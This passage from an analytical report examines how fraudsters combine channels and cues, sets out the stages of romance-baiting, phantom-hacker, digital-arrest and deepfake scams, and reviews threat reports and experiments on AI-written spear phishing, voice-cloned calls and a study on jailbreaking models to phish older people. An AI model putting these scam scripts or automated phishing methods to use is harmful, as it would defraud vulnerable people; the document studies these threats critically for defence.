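The organisation mattered most. The comparison in the first row is not quite fair, because the payroll calls came from a local number and the IRS calls from a Washington one. In a fairer comparison from the same data, IRS calls from a local number tricked 6 of 300 people, while payroll calls that made a threat tricked 21 of 300. The difference is still clear (*p* of about 0.003), though much smaller than thirteen to one.

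Part of the remaining advantage may come from publicity about tax scams. Recipients who rejected the IRS calls mostly said they knew the IRS would not ring them like this, and in 2017 fewer people had heard warnings about fake payroll offices. The study also used a different story for each organisation, so we can't tell whether people trusted their employer more or cared more about their pay.

The display row is the most relevant to added cues, because the screen seemed to confirm the voice's claim to be from the payroll office. The share of people possibly tricked rose from 7% to 10.3%, but with 300 people per group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 8. The paper's abstract lists spoofed caller ID as a factor with a significant effect, which the results support for the toll-free number but not for the displayed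 name. It would take a much larger trial to tell whether agreement between the screen and the voice makes the scam more effective.

Tu and colleagues recommended education and authenticated caller ID as defences. But a later eight-month trial found little benefit from the usual corporate training, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

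### Does a second channel add compliance?

The best-known figures on adding a second channel come from IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2022*. Companies hire IBM's security testers to send simulated phishing emails to company employees. Across targeted campaigns in 2020 and 2021, an average of 17.8% of recipients clicked. When the testers added phone calls, the rate was 53.2%, about three times as high.

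The figures come from IBM's own exercises, in which professionals made the calls and the outcome was a click, not a payment, but other writers soon treated them as a finding about criminals. Infosecurity Magazine attributed the increase to calls by "threat actors". *Multi-Medium Phishing Tactics Increase Attack Effectiveness by 300%* (Sjouwerman, 2022) presented the figures as evidence about real attacks. Its title also misstates the increase, which is about 200% (from 17.8% to 53.2%).

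IBM doesn't give the number of campaigns or recipients, and its report doesn't indicate that the testers chose at random who would receive a call. Companies that ordered calls may have differed from those that ordered only emails. Perhaps they had more staff who answered unknown numbers, or the testers researched those targets more carefully because the job was bigger. If employees at those companies would have clicked 30% of the time on the email alone, the calls added 23 percentage points to the click rate, not 35.

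A call also works as a reminder, and may simply get people to look for an email they would otherwise never have opened. In another simulated scam, 64% of people opened the email. If IBM's recipients opened theirs at the same rate, and a call made everyone else open it and click as often as those who had opened it unprompted, the click rate would rise from 17.8% to about 28%. A large part of the increase would then still be due to the caller's persuasion, differences between the companies, or both.

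Stephanie Carruthers, who runs such tests, suggests in IBM's *Why phishing is still the top attack method* that the voice itself reassures people. Some targets have told her that they found her email suspicious but were grateful for the call. They seem to have treated the call as confirmation of the email, although the same person was behind both. Correlation neglect would predict this double counting, but we can't tell from an anecdote whether that is the cause or whether people just find it hard to distrust someone friendly.

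The other simulated scam is more like Ruth's case, because it used several channels and targeted people outside work. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was almost 86. They planned to send everyone two letters about suspicious activity on their benefits file and to have a live agent phone them up to twice. They also emailed the warning to the 223 people whose email addresses they had. The calls began within days of the first letter.

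By the end, 441 people had neither answered nor called in. Another 97 spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave no information, and 106 (16.4%) "converted", a broad category that included people who gave personal information and people who only talked to the agent without questioning the call. About 12% of all participants shared personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers thought a real fraudster would do better, because their agent used no high-pressure tactics and the agency didn't exist.

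The trial shows that a campaign by letter, email and phone can get some older people to cooperate, but it doesn't show that combining the channels helped. Nobody received only a call, so there is no call-only group for comparison. The people who received emails can't serve as a comparison group either, because they were the ones with an address on file, and people who use email may differ in other ways. The email itself had little effect, as only 8 of the 143 people who opened it clicked the link.

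There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigned people to receive either a fraudulent email alone or the same email plus a call or text. Comparisons between channels don't show whether adding a second channel increases compliance. For example, KnowBe4's *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It’s Ringing* cites a 2026 Verizon report that found phone attacks 40% more successful than email phishing, but that figure compares the two channels used separately.

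Survey researchers have studied a similar question with honest requests, because they often write to people before phoning them. In 2007, de Leeuw and colleagues combined studies that compared telephone surveys with and without an advance letter. On average, the letter raised the response rate from 58% to 66%. Among people the interviewers reached, cooperation rose from 64% to 75%. The rise in cooperation suggests that the letter made people more willing to take part once they were on the phone.

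The increase from 58% to 66% is about 14% in relative terms, far less than IBM's tripling, but it could still help a fraudster. Suppose each message has an independent 10% chance of exposing the fraud. A second message must then raise compliance among people who don't notice anything wrong by about 11% for two messages to succeed as often as one. An effect the size of the advance letter's would put the fraudster slightly ahead. If each message has a 20% chance of exposing the fraud, the required increase is 25%, and the fraudster would do better with one message.

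The comparison has limits. A survey takes a few minutes of someone's time, not £9,000, and a genuine letter is real evidence that the later call is honest. People may also have become more suspicious since 2007. *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research* reports interviews about recruiting older people for research, in which participants said that repeated voicemails and an agreed time for the next call made them feel safer. These steps eased the fear of scams only to a limited extent, even though the callers were genuine.

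A second channel probably helps in some circumstances, and the survey evidence suggests a moderate effect rather than a threefold one. A live caller who can answer questions may well add more than a letter does, but the channel would account for only part of that gain.

### Why small effects can go with large losses

Most single techniques change compliance modestly, yet fraudsters take large sums. In 2022, older Americans filed close to half a million fraud reports with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and reported losses of more than $1.5 billion, or over $3,000 per report, according to Yu and colleagues. An effect size measures how many more people comply, while losses also depend on how many people fraudsters contact and how much each victim pays.

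Suppose a gang texts 100,000 people, one in a hundred replies, and 2% of those who reply eventually pay £9,000 each. The gang makes £180,000 from 20 victims. If a new technique raises the share of repliers who pay from 2% to 3%, the gang earns another £90,000, even though the technique's *r* among repliers is only about 0.03, far below the figures for low-balling or foot-in-the-door.

This example includes a selection effect, because the gang spends its time only on people who have replied. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 16% of all participants converted, compared with about half of those who answered the phone and 12 of the 17 who rang the number in the letter themselves. The researchers take the last figure as a sign that people who call in are more vulnerable. That is plausible, but with only 17 callers, the difference from those who answered could easily be chance (*p* of about 0.11). Someone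 who rings a number in a fraudulent letter has already shown that she believes at least part of the story, so the fraudster doesn't have to identify vulnerable people in advance.

Repeated attempts also increase the number of victims. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of a large company, found that a significant fraction of employees eventually fell for phishing if the exposure continued. The probability that one person falls for at least one of *n* attempts, if each has the same chance *p* and the attempts are independent, is:

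1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 15 attempts would catch about 37% of people. But the formula holds only if everyone is equally susceptible. Suppose one person in ten has a 30% chance of being caught each time and everyone else has none. The average for a single attempt is still 3%, yet 15 attempts would catch only about 10% of people, because the repeated attempts succeed on the same few.

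Conformity experiments suggest that people differ in how susceptible they are to group pressure. In a 2019 repeat of Asch's experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% of participants went along with the group at least once. If everyone had the 33% chance of conforming on each answer that Franzen and Mader found, about 86% would have conformed at least once within five trials, and these experiments normally use more than five. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies, but it suggests that repeated attempts sway more of the susceptible people without eventually swaying everyone.

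The remaining explanation is that cues accumulate. Suppose that only 1% of people would comply with a bare request, and that each added cue multiplies the odds of complying by 1.9, which is equivalent to an *r* of 0.16 when about half of people comply. Three cues would raise compliance to about 6.5%, and five to about 20%. Several modest effects could therefore produce a large one if each cue still has its full effect when the others are present.

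That condition is doubtful. Two extra people urging obedience added little in Milgram's laboratory, where the experimenter was already insisting. The authority cue in the student phishing experiment reduced compliance. Tu and colleagues expected scammers to combine every feature that seemed to help, but tested most features against a single standard call and never tested the full combination. Some cues may also be redundant. If Ruth already believes that the bank is calling, a logo in an email can't make her believe it much more.

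All three explanations leave out the false story itself. In a typical compliance experiment, the person understands roughly what she is agreeing to and could decline. Ruth, by contrast, thinks she is protecting her savings. If the caller's account were true, moving the money would be sensible, so once she believes him he doesn't need a powerful technique to make her act. The Arizona results fit this, since changing the organisation and its story had a much clearer effect than changing the voice, the accent or the name on the screen. Tu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which women rang 50 colleagues who already knew them and asked for their online banking usernames and passwords, and 32% handed them over. The experiment had no comparison group, but the callers did not have to invent a relationship.

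If selection and repeated attempts account for most losses, someone like Ruth is at risk mainly because fraudsters contact so many people, and a third message may add nothing once she has answered the phone. If cues accumulate, removing one should help her even late in the call. An experiment could distinguish between these two explanations by waiting until people had responded to a first message, then randomly choosing who receives a second.

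## Fraud scripts, and how criminals use AI in them

A fraud script is the fixed order of roles, messages and requests that a gang follows with each target. In romance baiting, for example, criminals build an intimate relationship with the victim by text and then steer them into a fake investment. In the "phantom hacker" fraud, people posing as a technician, a bank employee and a government official contact the same person in turn. In India's "digital arrest" fraud, people posing as police keep the victim on a video call while they demand money. The Arup case was a single fraud in January 2024, in which criminals used an email and a deepfake video meeting to take about $25 million from an engineering firm. This is the Hong Kong case that Ashraf coded.

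### Four scripts, stage by stage

| Stage | Romance baiting | Phantom hacker | Digital arrest | Arup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Text, social media, advert or dating app: friendliness | Pop-up, call, text or email: a known company's name and a computer fault | Phone call: an official title and an accusation | Email: the finance chief's name |
| Main channel afterwards | Chat app: daily attention from a wealthy admirer | Phone, with remote access to the victim's computer: expertise and alarm | Video call: a uniform and a police-station backdrop | Video meeting: familiar faces and voices |
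| Apparent confirmation | An investment group, and a website showing profits | A call from the "bank", then one from the "government" | Forged documents and more "officials" | Several "colleagues" in one meeting |
| Secrecy | A private chat, away from the site where they met | Orders to hide the real reason for the transfers | Orders to stay on camera and tell nobody | A "secret" transaction |
| Before the main payment | A small investment that pays out | Installing a program and opening bank accounts | Answering questions about identity and savings | Joining the meeting |

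Romance baiting starts in places where strangers might meet. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes how the fraudster soon moves the conversation to a messaging app and often introduces the victim to a group of supposed investment experts. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand "taxes" and fees.

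Victims' early withdrawals often go through, according to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues based on interviews with scam industry insiders. A real payout costs the gang money, so it is better evidence of a genuine investment than a logo. It is still weak evidence, because a gang that hopes to take $10,000 later can easily afford to return $100 now.

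In the phantom hacker fraud, each impostor prepares the victim for the next one. According to the FBI's *"Phantom Hacker" Scams Target Senior Citizens*, the false technician gets remote access to the victim's computer, pretends to find a hacker, and asks her to open her financial accounts to look for unauthorised charges. This shows the gang which account is worth the most. He then tells her to expect a call from that bank's fraud department. When an accomplice calls, posing as the bank, the technician seems to have been right, much as Ruth's caller seemed genuine because he knew about the £640.

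The "bank" then tells the victim to move her money to a "safe" account, sometimes in several transfers over days or months. A "government official" may contact her next. If she becomes suspicious of the official, the gang may send an email or a letter on what looks like official letterhead. Because the gang sends these in response to doubt, the number of messages and channels varies between victims.

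In May 2024, India's home ministry issued an alert describing a fraud called digital arrest. A caller tells the target that a parcel sent by or to them contains drugs, false passports or other contraband, or that a relative is in custody. The fraudsters, in uniform and in studios made to look like police stations, then make some victims stay visible on a video call until they pay. In a radio address that October, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said Indian law has no such thing as digital arrest. He divided the fraud into three steps: collecting personal information, creating fear and applying time pressure.

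Moving from a phone call to video lets these fraudsters show the victim a uniform and watch her to see whether she is talking to someone else. They can also stage official proceedings. In 2024, the chairman of the Indian textile group Vardhman lost 70 million rupees, then about $830,000, after attending a fake online court hearing in which a man posed as the country's chief justice.

Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the company in the Hong Kong fraud. The city's police had already outlined what happened. An employee suspected phishing after receiving a message about a secret transaction, sent in the name of the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. The employee dropped those doubts after a video meeting in which the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues, then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

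The fraudsters had recorded the deepfakes in advance, so the "colleagues" could not hold a real conversation. Police said the fraudsters had the employee give an introduction, issued instructions and ended the meeting. The fraud used AI for the faces and voices, but it didn't need a system that could answer questions.

### What the scripts have in common

All four scripts move the target somewhere few other people can see what is happening. Gressel and colleagues note that leaving a dating site or social network also takes the conversation outside that platform's safeguards. But any multi-channel fraud would involve a change of channel, so finding one in all four scripts is weak evidence of why they work.

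The apparent confirmation is more informative than the change of channel, because a fraudster could change channels without introducing anyone new. Three of the scripts bring in more people or organisations, and romance baiting adds a trading platform and often a group of investors. All the confirmations come from the same gang, so a victim who treats them as separate evidence shows correlation neglect.

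Criminals tell the victim to keep the matter secret so that the people most likely to object, such as a sceptical relative, don't hear about it. In the phantom hacker version, they also have the victim hide the real reason for her transfers. Bank staff who ask why she is moving her savings may then hear an ordinary explanation and let the payment through.

The scripts differ most in their use of small requests before large ones. Romance baiting and the phantom hacker fraud build up through a clear series of requests, while the only small request to the Arup employee was to join a meeting. Foot-in-the-door experiments found modest effects, and the early steps may matter more for practical reasons. Installing a program gives the gang access to the computer, and answering questions about savings tells it how much to demand.

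### Why case records can't isolate the second channel

Suppose a gang texts 1,000 people. 900 ignore the text and 100 reply. The gang rings everyone who replied, and 20 of them pay. In a complete record, 20% of the people who received a text and a call paid, compared with none of those who received only a text. That gap doesn't show that the call was effective, because the record would be the same if those 20 people had been ready to pay by text and the call had added nothing.

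Real records are less complete than this, because police files and news reports consist mostly of successful frauds. They would include the 20 people who paid but few of the other 980. We can learn from these records which channels successful gangs use, but we can't calculate how much each channel changes the chance of success.

We could make the opposite mistake with the phantom hacker letter. The gang sends it to people who already have doubts, so recipients may pay less often than other targets even if the letter makes them more likely to pay. Comparing the two groups would then make an effective letter look useless.

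The Arup case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, since the employee distrusted the email but complied after the meeting. That is good reason to think the meeting mattered. We can't tell whether the employee was persuaded by the video, the number of colleagues, or simply a second contact about a transaction they had begun to take seriously.

### Inside the scam compounds

People who work for scam operations see failed scams as well as successful ones. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 of these workers, mainly about compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking. The other 30 held positions such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers also interviewed five victims.

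The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and for safety they took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two researchers independently classified a shared set of interviews and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This agreement shows that they read the notes in the same way, but it doesn't establish that every account was accurate. The researchers interviewed only people they had confirmed to be physically safe, so the sample leaves out anyone still in danger.

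Gressel and colleagues divide romance baiting into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers send many messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and find out which of the people who answer are worth pursuing. In the Line stage, they keep up a friendly or romantic conversation with the victim for weeks or months. In the Sinker stage, the gang gets the victim to invest.

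The team reconstructed the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by personnel staff. Low-level workers on the Hook and Line stages made up 87% of the division, or roughly 260 people. The other 40 or so ran the Sinker stage, planned strategy, laundered money and maintained the technology. The 87% figure comes from this one division, and others may be organised differently, although the paper's abstract gives it as the share of all "scam labor".

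Workers begin filtering targets in the first few conversations. They have to find out a person's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, which the team uses to decide whether to continue. The team looks for money and for signs that the person may be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness and quick replies. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom answer, keep expressing doubts or don't form a bond.

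A victim's doubt can therefore make a romance-baiting gang give up, but it can prompt a phantom hacker gang to send a letter on government letterhead. One likely reason is that a doubtful romance target might take weeks of work and never pay, whereas the phantom hacker gang has often seen the victim's account balances by the time she objects and can send another letter with almost no effort.

Filtering can also lead studies to overstate how much of victims' isolation the fraud caused. If a gang drops everyone who lives with a watchful family, the people who eventually pay will tend to be isolated, even if the conversations did nothing to isolate them.

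When a worker has won a valuable target's trust, the gang hands the target over to senior staff for the Sinker stage. Insiders said this stage was too important to leave to junior workers because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. It requires someone who can improvise, recognise hesitation and answer objections while managing the fake platform and the movement of money. Several people may already have written as the same admirer during the Line stage, so a romance victim may have spoken to a whole team while believing she knew one person. A phantom hacker victim may think three organisations have contacted her when all the contact came from one gang.

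### What AI does for the workers

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in their interviews in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The researchers class a use of AI as routine if at least 75% of the 34 described it. Three uses of tools like ChatGPT were routine: improving the tone and fluency of drafts, translating, and drafting replies from the chat history. Brief video calls with swapped faces were also routine.

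Fewer than 35% described other uses, which were still at an early stage. Some groups generated varied opening messages, shared collections of instructions that had worked, or tested ways for one worker to run several chats at once.

Polishing and translation help fraudsters because a long conversation gives the victim many chances to notice something odd. Suppose each message has an independent 1% chance of giving the fraud away. After 100 messages, about 37% of targets would still have noticed nothing. If better language halves the risk to 0.5%, that rises to about 61%. The chances aren't independent in practice, but a small improvement can add up over weeks of chat. Translation also lets a gang switch workers to victims in another country without finding people who speak the language.

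The insiders did not report full automation of the Line stage or of a whole scam. Gressel and colleagues mention reports of automated Hook messages and say they saw automation increase in the Hook and early Line stages over the previous year. Their method would probably miss the most automated operations, because a fraud that needs only a few programmers has no compound full of workers who could later escape and talk to researchers.

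### Why a gang might keep its workers

The insiders said cost was the main barrier to automation. Coerced labour was cheaper than connecting software to a model through an API, which providers usually charge for by the amount of text. Compounds pay for housing, guards and protection from local authorities, but they recover some money by charging workers inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider was even billed for "breathing seaside air".

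A gang would care about more than the price of a conversation. Let *V* be the average amount a paying victim loses, *p* the share of conversations that end in payment, and *c* the cost of each conversation. Automation is then more profitable if:

V × (p with AI − p with workers) > c with AI − c with workers

Suppose each victim who pays loses $10,000 on average, and AI adds $20 to the cost of each conversation. The gang would make more money with AI if it raised the share of conversations ending in payment by more than 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to just over 1.2%. If AI instead saved $20 per conversation but reduced that share from 1% to 0.7%, the gang would lose an average of $30 in income per conversation, $10 more than it saved.

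Expensive models could still be worth using if they won more trust, as they did in a seven-day chat experiment by the same researchers, and cheap models might not be worth using if victims found them less convincing. A gang that rejects automation only because of its price is assuming that AI would do about as well as its workers. The gang may also have too few senior staff for the Sinker stage, in which case doubling the number of trusting victims would bring in little extra money, because the same 40 people would have to deal with all of them.

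Gressel and colleagues expect end-to-end automation eventually, because API prices are falling, police are closing compounds, and gangs copy competitors who make more money. In the shorter term, they expect people to keep running the Sinker stage. Lower prices would not remove the need for skilled people at the end. The price comparison comes from interviews in 2024 and 2025, so it may already be out of date.

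### Threat reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

AI companies can see some of this activity because criminals use their products. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that was trying to make its existing work more efficient and error-free. Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot powered by AI models in its August case studies.

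OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated operation. The company banned accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Social media adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist, which sent targets to the messaging app Telegram. There, an automated system and human workers using ChatGPT both chatted with them. The "receptionist" then passed each target to a "mentor", who pressed him to complete tasks that required increasingly large payments.

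This closely resembles the structure the insiders described, including the hand-over before the largest payments. The network had separate departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work. One account comes from interviews and the other from activity on OpenAI's systems, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two reports based on the same police statement would be. AI had taken over more of the early conversation, but people still ran the later stages.

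OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed, and the company couldn't verify their claims about victims or income. It says the targeted adverts were an important reason people responded. Better AI-written messages would not have helped much without a way to reach the right men.

The same February report describes a fraud against people who had already lost money. The scammers posed as law firms that could recover it, and OpenAI found a linked website that imitated the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT most often for translation, but also to produce false professional credentials and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking outside help. The fake website undermines independent checks, because a victim who searches online for somewhere to report a fraud could reach another part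 of the same fraud. Looking up a contact is therefore safe only if it leads to the genuine organisation.

By July, OpenAI had banned another network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes workers who mixed romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation frauds. Some posed as law enforcement and demanded fines for serious crimes, much like digital arrest scams. Others used dating profiles to introduce investments. When a gang can switch scripts this easily, its frauds are hard to count by type, and shutting down one script may lead it to use another.

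Government-backed hackers also use AI to build trust before they attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls this "rapport-building phishing", where a model helps keep up a believable conversation before the victim receives anything harmful. An Iranian group used Google's Gemini model to research targets and devise suitable personas, and a North Korean group that poses as recruiters used it to profile people in the defence industry. By February, Google had found one tool, AutoGPT, advertised as able to create and maintain autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone was using such capabilities in real attacks. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models.

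Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a campaign, which the company attributes to Russian espionage, in which AI-driven workflows prepared websites for phishing attacks, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. A person stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. This is much closer to an unsupervised campaign than a worker pasting messages into a chatbot, but sending an email and checking for a break-in is simpler than keeping up a relationship for weeks and then persuading someone to transfer her savings.

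The September report also mentions a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so they don't show how common such operations are. Providers also see only the activity on their own models. OpenAI notes that offenders may use different models for different parts of an operation, so one company may see the translations while another, or nobody, sees the rest.

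| Operation | Work done with AI | Work people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds in the insider interviews | Polishing, translation, reply drafts, face-swapped calls | Running the chats and taking the money |
| Fake dating service | Advert texts, the first chatbot, part of the Telegram chat | Pressing targets for payments, supervision |
| Fake law firms | Translation, promotional content, forged credentials | Corresponding with victims and collecting fees |
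| Espionage phishing | Preparing websites, sending emails, watching for results | Refining the workflows |

### The FBI's figures for 2025

The best-known official count of AI in fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which classed 22,364 of the complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related, with reported losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2.2% of its 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses. The 2025 report was IC3's first with a section on AI, so there are no earlier figures for comparison (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026).

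The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, but the label doesn't confirm that anyone used AI. The total could be too high because it can include people who paid into a fake "AI trading" scheme in which a person wrote every message. It could also be too low because it leaves out victims who spent months talking to a chatbot without realizing it.

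| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of this type | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
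| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as, for example, an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. AI-linked losses in this category came to $30.3 million in US complaints, and one case the size of Arup's would account for most of that. Very large deepfake frauds against companies are therefore either rare in these complaints or seldom recognised as involving AI. Voice-cloning frauds in which a relative seems to be in trouble also account for a small part of total AI-linked losses, at just over $5 million.

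Investment fraud makes up about 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so a victim of romance baiting may appear under investment or under romance. The bureau attributes $7.2 billion of all losses in 2025 to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which includes many romance baiting scams. The categories in the breakdown by crime type add up to about 13,500 AI-related complaints and $799 million, well short of the overall totals.

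The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the large share of investment frauds among AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud, the average was about $145,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $119,000 for all complaints. In romance fraud, the average was lower for complaints that mentioned AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 for all complaints. Victims of larger losses may also be more likely to mention AI because they investigate more or describe what happened in more detail.

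The FBI argues that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI may be involved, which may well be true, especially given how many insiders use ChatGPT. The FBI bases this on the gap between $632 million in AI-linked investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses. But the gap alone can't show it, because we would see the same gap if most of these frauds used no AI.

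Many victims also never report a fraud because they are ashamed, expect no help, or don't know they were defrauded. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, more than seven times what they reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion.

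The second estimate is also about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. The federation seems to have multiplied both totals by the same factor, which assumes that victims of AI-related fraud report it as often as other fraud victims do. The estimate also relies on the FBI's way of identifying AI. If most people who talk to a chatbot never find out, multiplying the complaints of those who did won't give the true total.

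## Experiments in which AI systems try to influence people

Complaints and threat reports show that criminals use AI, but not whether it works better than a person doing the same job. To find out, researchers have similar people deal with either an AI or a human and compare the results. Since 2024, several teams have run experiments with phishing emails, scam calls, a week of friendly chat, and arguments about politics and charity. Most tested one step through one channel, and they measured different outcomes: clicks, stated intentions, app installations, small donations or changes of opinion.

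### Clicks on AI-written emails

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built software that searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an email containing a link. To test it, they randomly divided 101 students and other people connected with universities into four groups of about 25. Each person received one email.

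| Group | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A generic message adapted from spam | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| AI with human help | A separate email for each person, with corrections where needed | 56% |

The researchers conclude that the AI performed on par with human experts, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to about 28 in the AI's. The experts also wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI wrote to each person individually. An expert might have done better by spending half an hour on each target.

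The 42-point gap between the AI and the control group is too large to be due to chance. But the control email was spam that the team had toned down until email programs accepted it, so the gap mainly shows that relevant emails work better than generic ones.

Participants were probably easier targets than fraudsters normally find. They had signed up for a study and expected "targeted marketing emails". They had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the software find the right person. The software produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

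On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, and some of the others may never have seen the email. Counting only the 60 wouldn't correct for this, because the researchers classed people as active if they claimed their gift card or clicked the link. About 44 people clicked, so the overall click rate would be about 73% even if all the inactive people had read the email and ignored it.

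The AI's clearest advantage was its cost. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. The AI did it for roughly four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the published version, defines "fully automated" as running from gathering information to delivering the email without human intervention. People still wrote the instructions that the software gave the model. The test ended with the click, so the AI never had to answer a question or overcome a doubt. The software used GPT-4o for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing. Newer models have superseded both, so the click rates are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

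A later test produced far fewer clicks. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, one to three each. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, or about 4.5% per email. The paper's term for people who clicked is "compromised".

This doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the emails and recruitment differed. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them cautious. The study also had no control emails and no human-written ones, so we can't tell whether using AI made any difference. We can't rank the models either. Emails written by Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91 and those by OpenAI's got none out of 33, but a gap that large could easily be chance (*p* of about 0.11, treating the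 emails as independent). Newer models have also superseded the ones tested.

### What people say they would do

Vishing is phishing by voice call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 American adults each heard a recording or read a transcript of one simulated scam call and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The calls were drawn from 37 versions of five stories. Overall, 16.5% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure".

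The highest share of people who would or might have complied was 36.1%, for a story about a sister in distress told in a cloned voice. The odds of compliance were 5.33 times as high for this story as for a call about a payment card, which implies a share of roughly 10% for the card call.

Voice cloning may not explain much of that difference. A donation appeal read by a human stranger reached 32.6%, so the story may matter more than the voice. The recording was also made for many strangers and couldn't use a voice that each listener knew, such as a sister's, so the study didn't test the familiarity that makes a cloned voice useful to a fraudster.

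Participants could barely tell the AI voices from the human ones. They correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. Someone who ignored the recordings and guessed "AI" seven times out of ten would score about 70% on AI voices and 30% on human ones. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) also found that 22 people who judged 16 recordings performed near chance, although their confidence was moderate to high.

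The 16.5% figure measures stated intention, so it could be too high or too low as an estimate for real calls. People listening to a recording have no money at stake, but they also don't face a live caller who can answer objections, set a deadline and make it awkward to hang up. In Hofling's hospital study, far more nurses complied with a phone call than other nurses, asked on paper, said they would. The true rate among people who stay on the line could therefore be much higher than 16.5%.

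But the true compliance rate among all the people a fraudster calls could be much lower, because many never answer. In the Arizona State University trial, only 3.7% of the people called complied. Counting "unsure" as compliance also raises the reported rate, since an unsure person might hang up and call the bank. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey about AI-written spear-phishing emails, similarly warns that choosing "open link" in a hypothetical question is not the same as clicking.

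*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) had 240 participants hold live conversations with automated voice bots. Many revealed sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about phone scams. This experiment is closer to a real call and gives better evidence that an AI can keep a deceptive call going, though the participants had agreed to take part in an experiment.

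The difference between words and behaviour matters even more for a figure from *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested SEAR, a system in which a person wearing augmented-reality glasses talks to a target face to face. The glasses record the target's face, voice and surroundings. A model combines these recordings with the target's public social media posts and suggests what the wearer should say to open the conversation, keep it going and finally win the target's trust. Sixty participants took turns as wearer and target.

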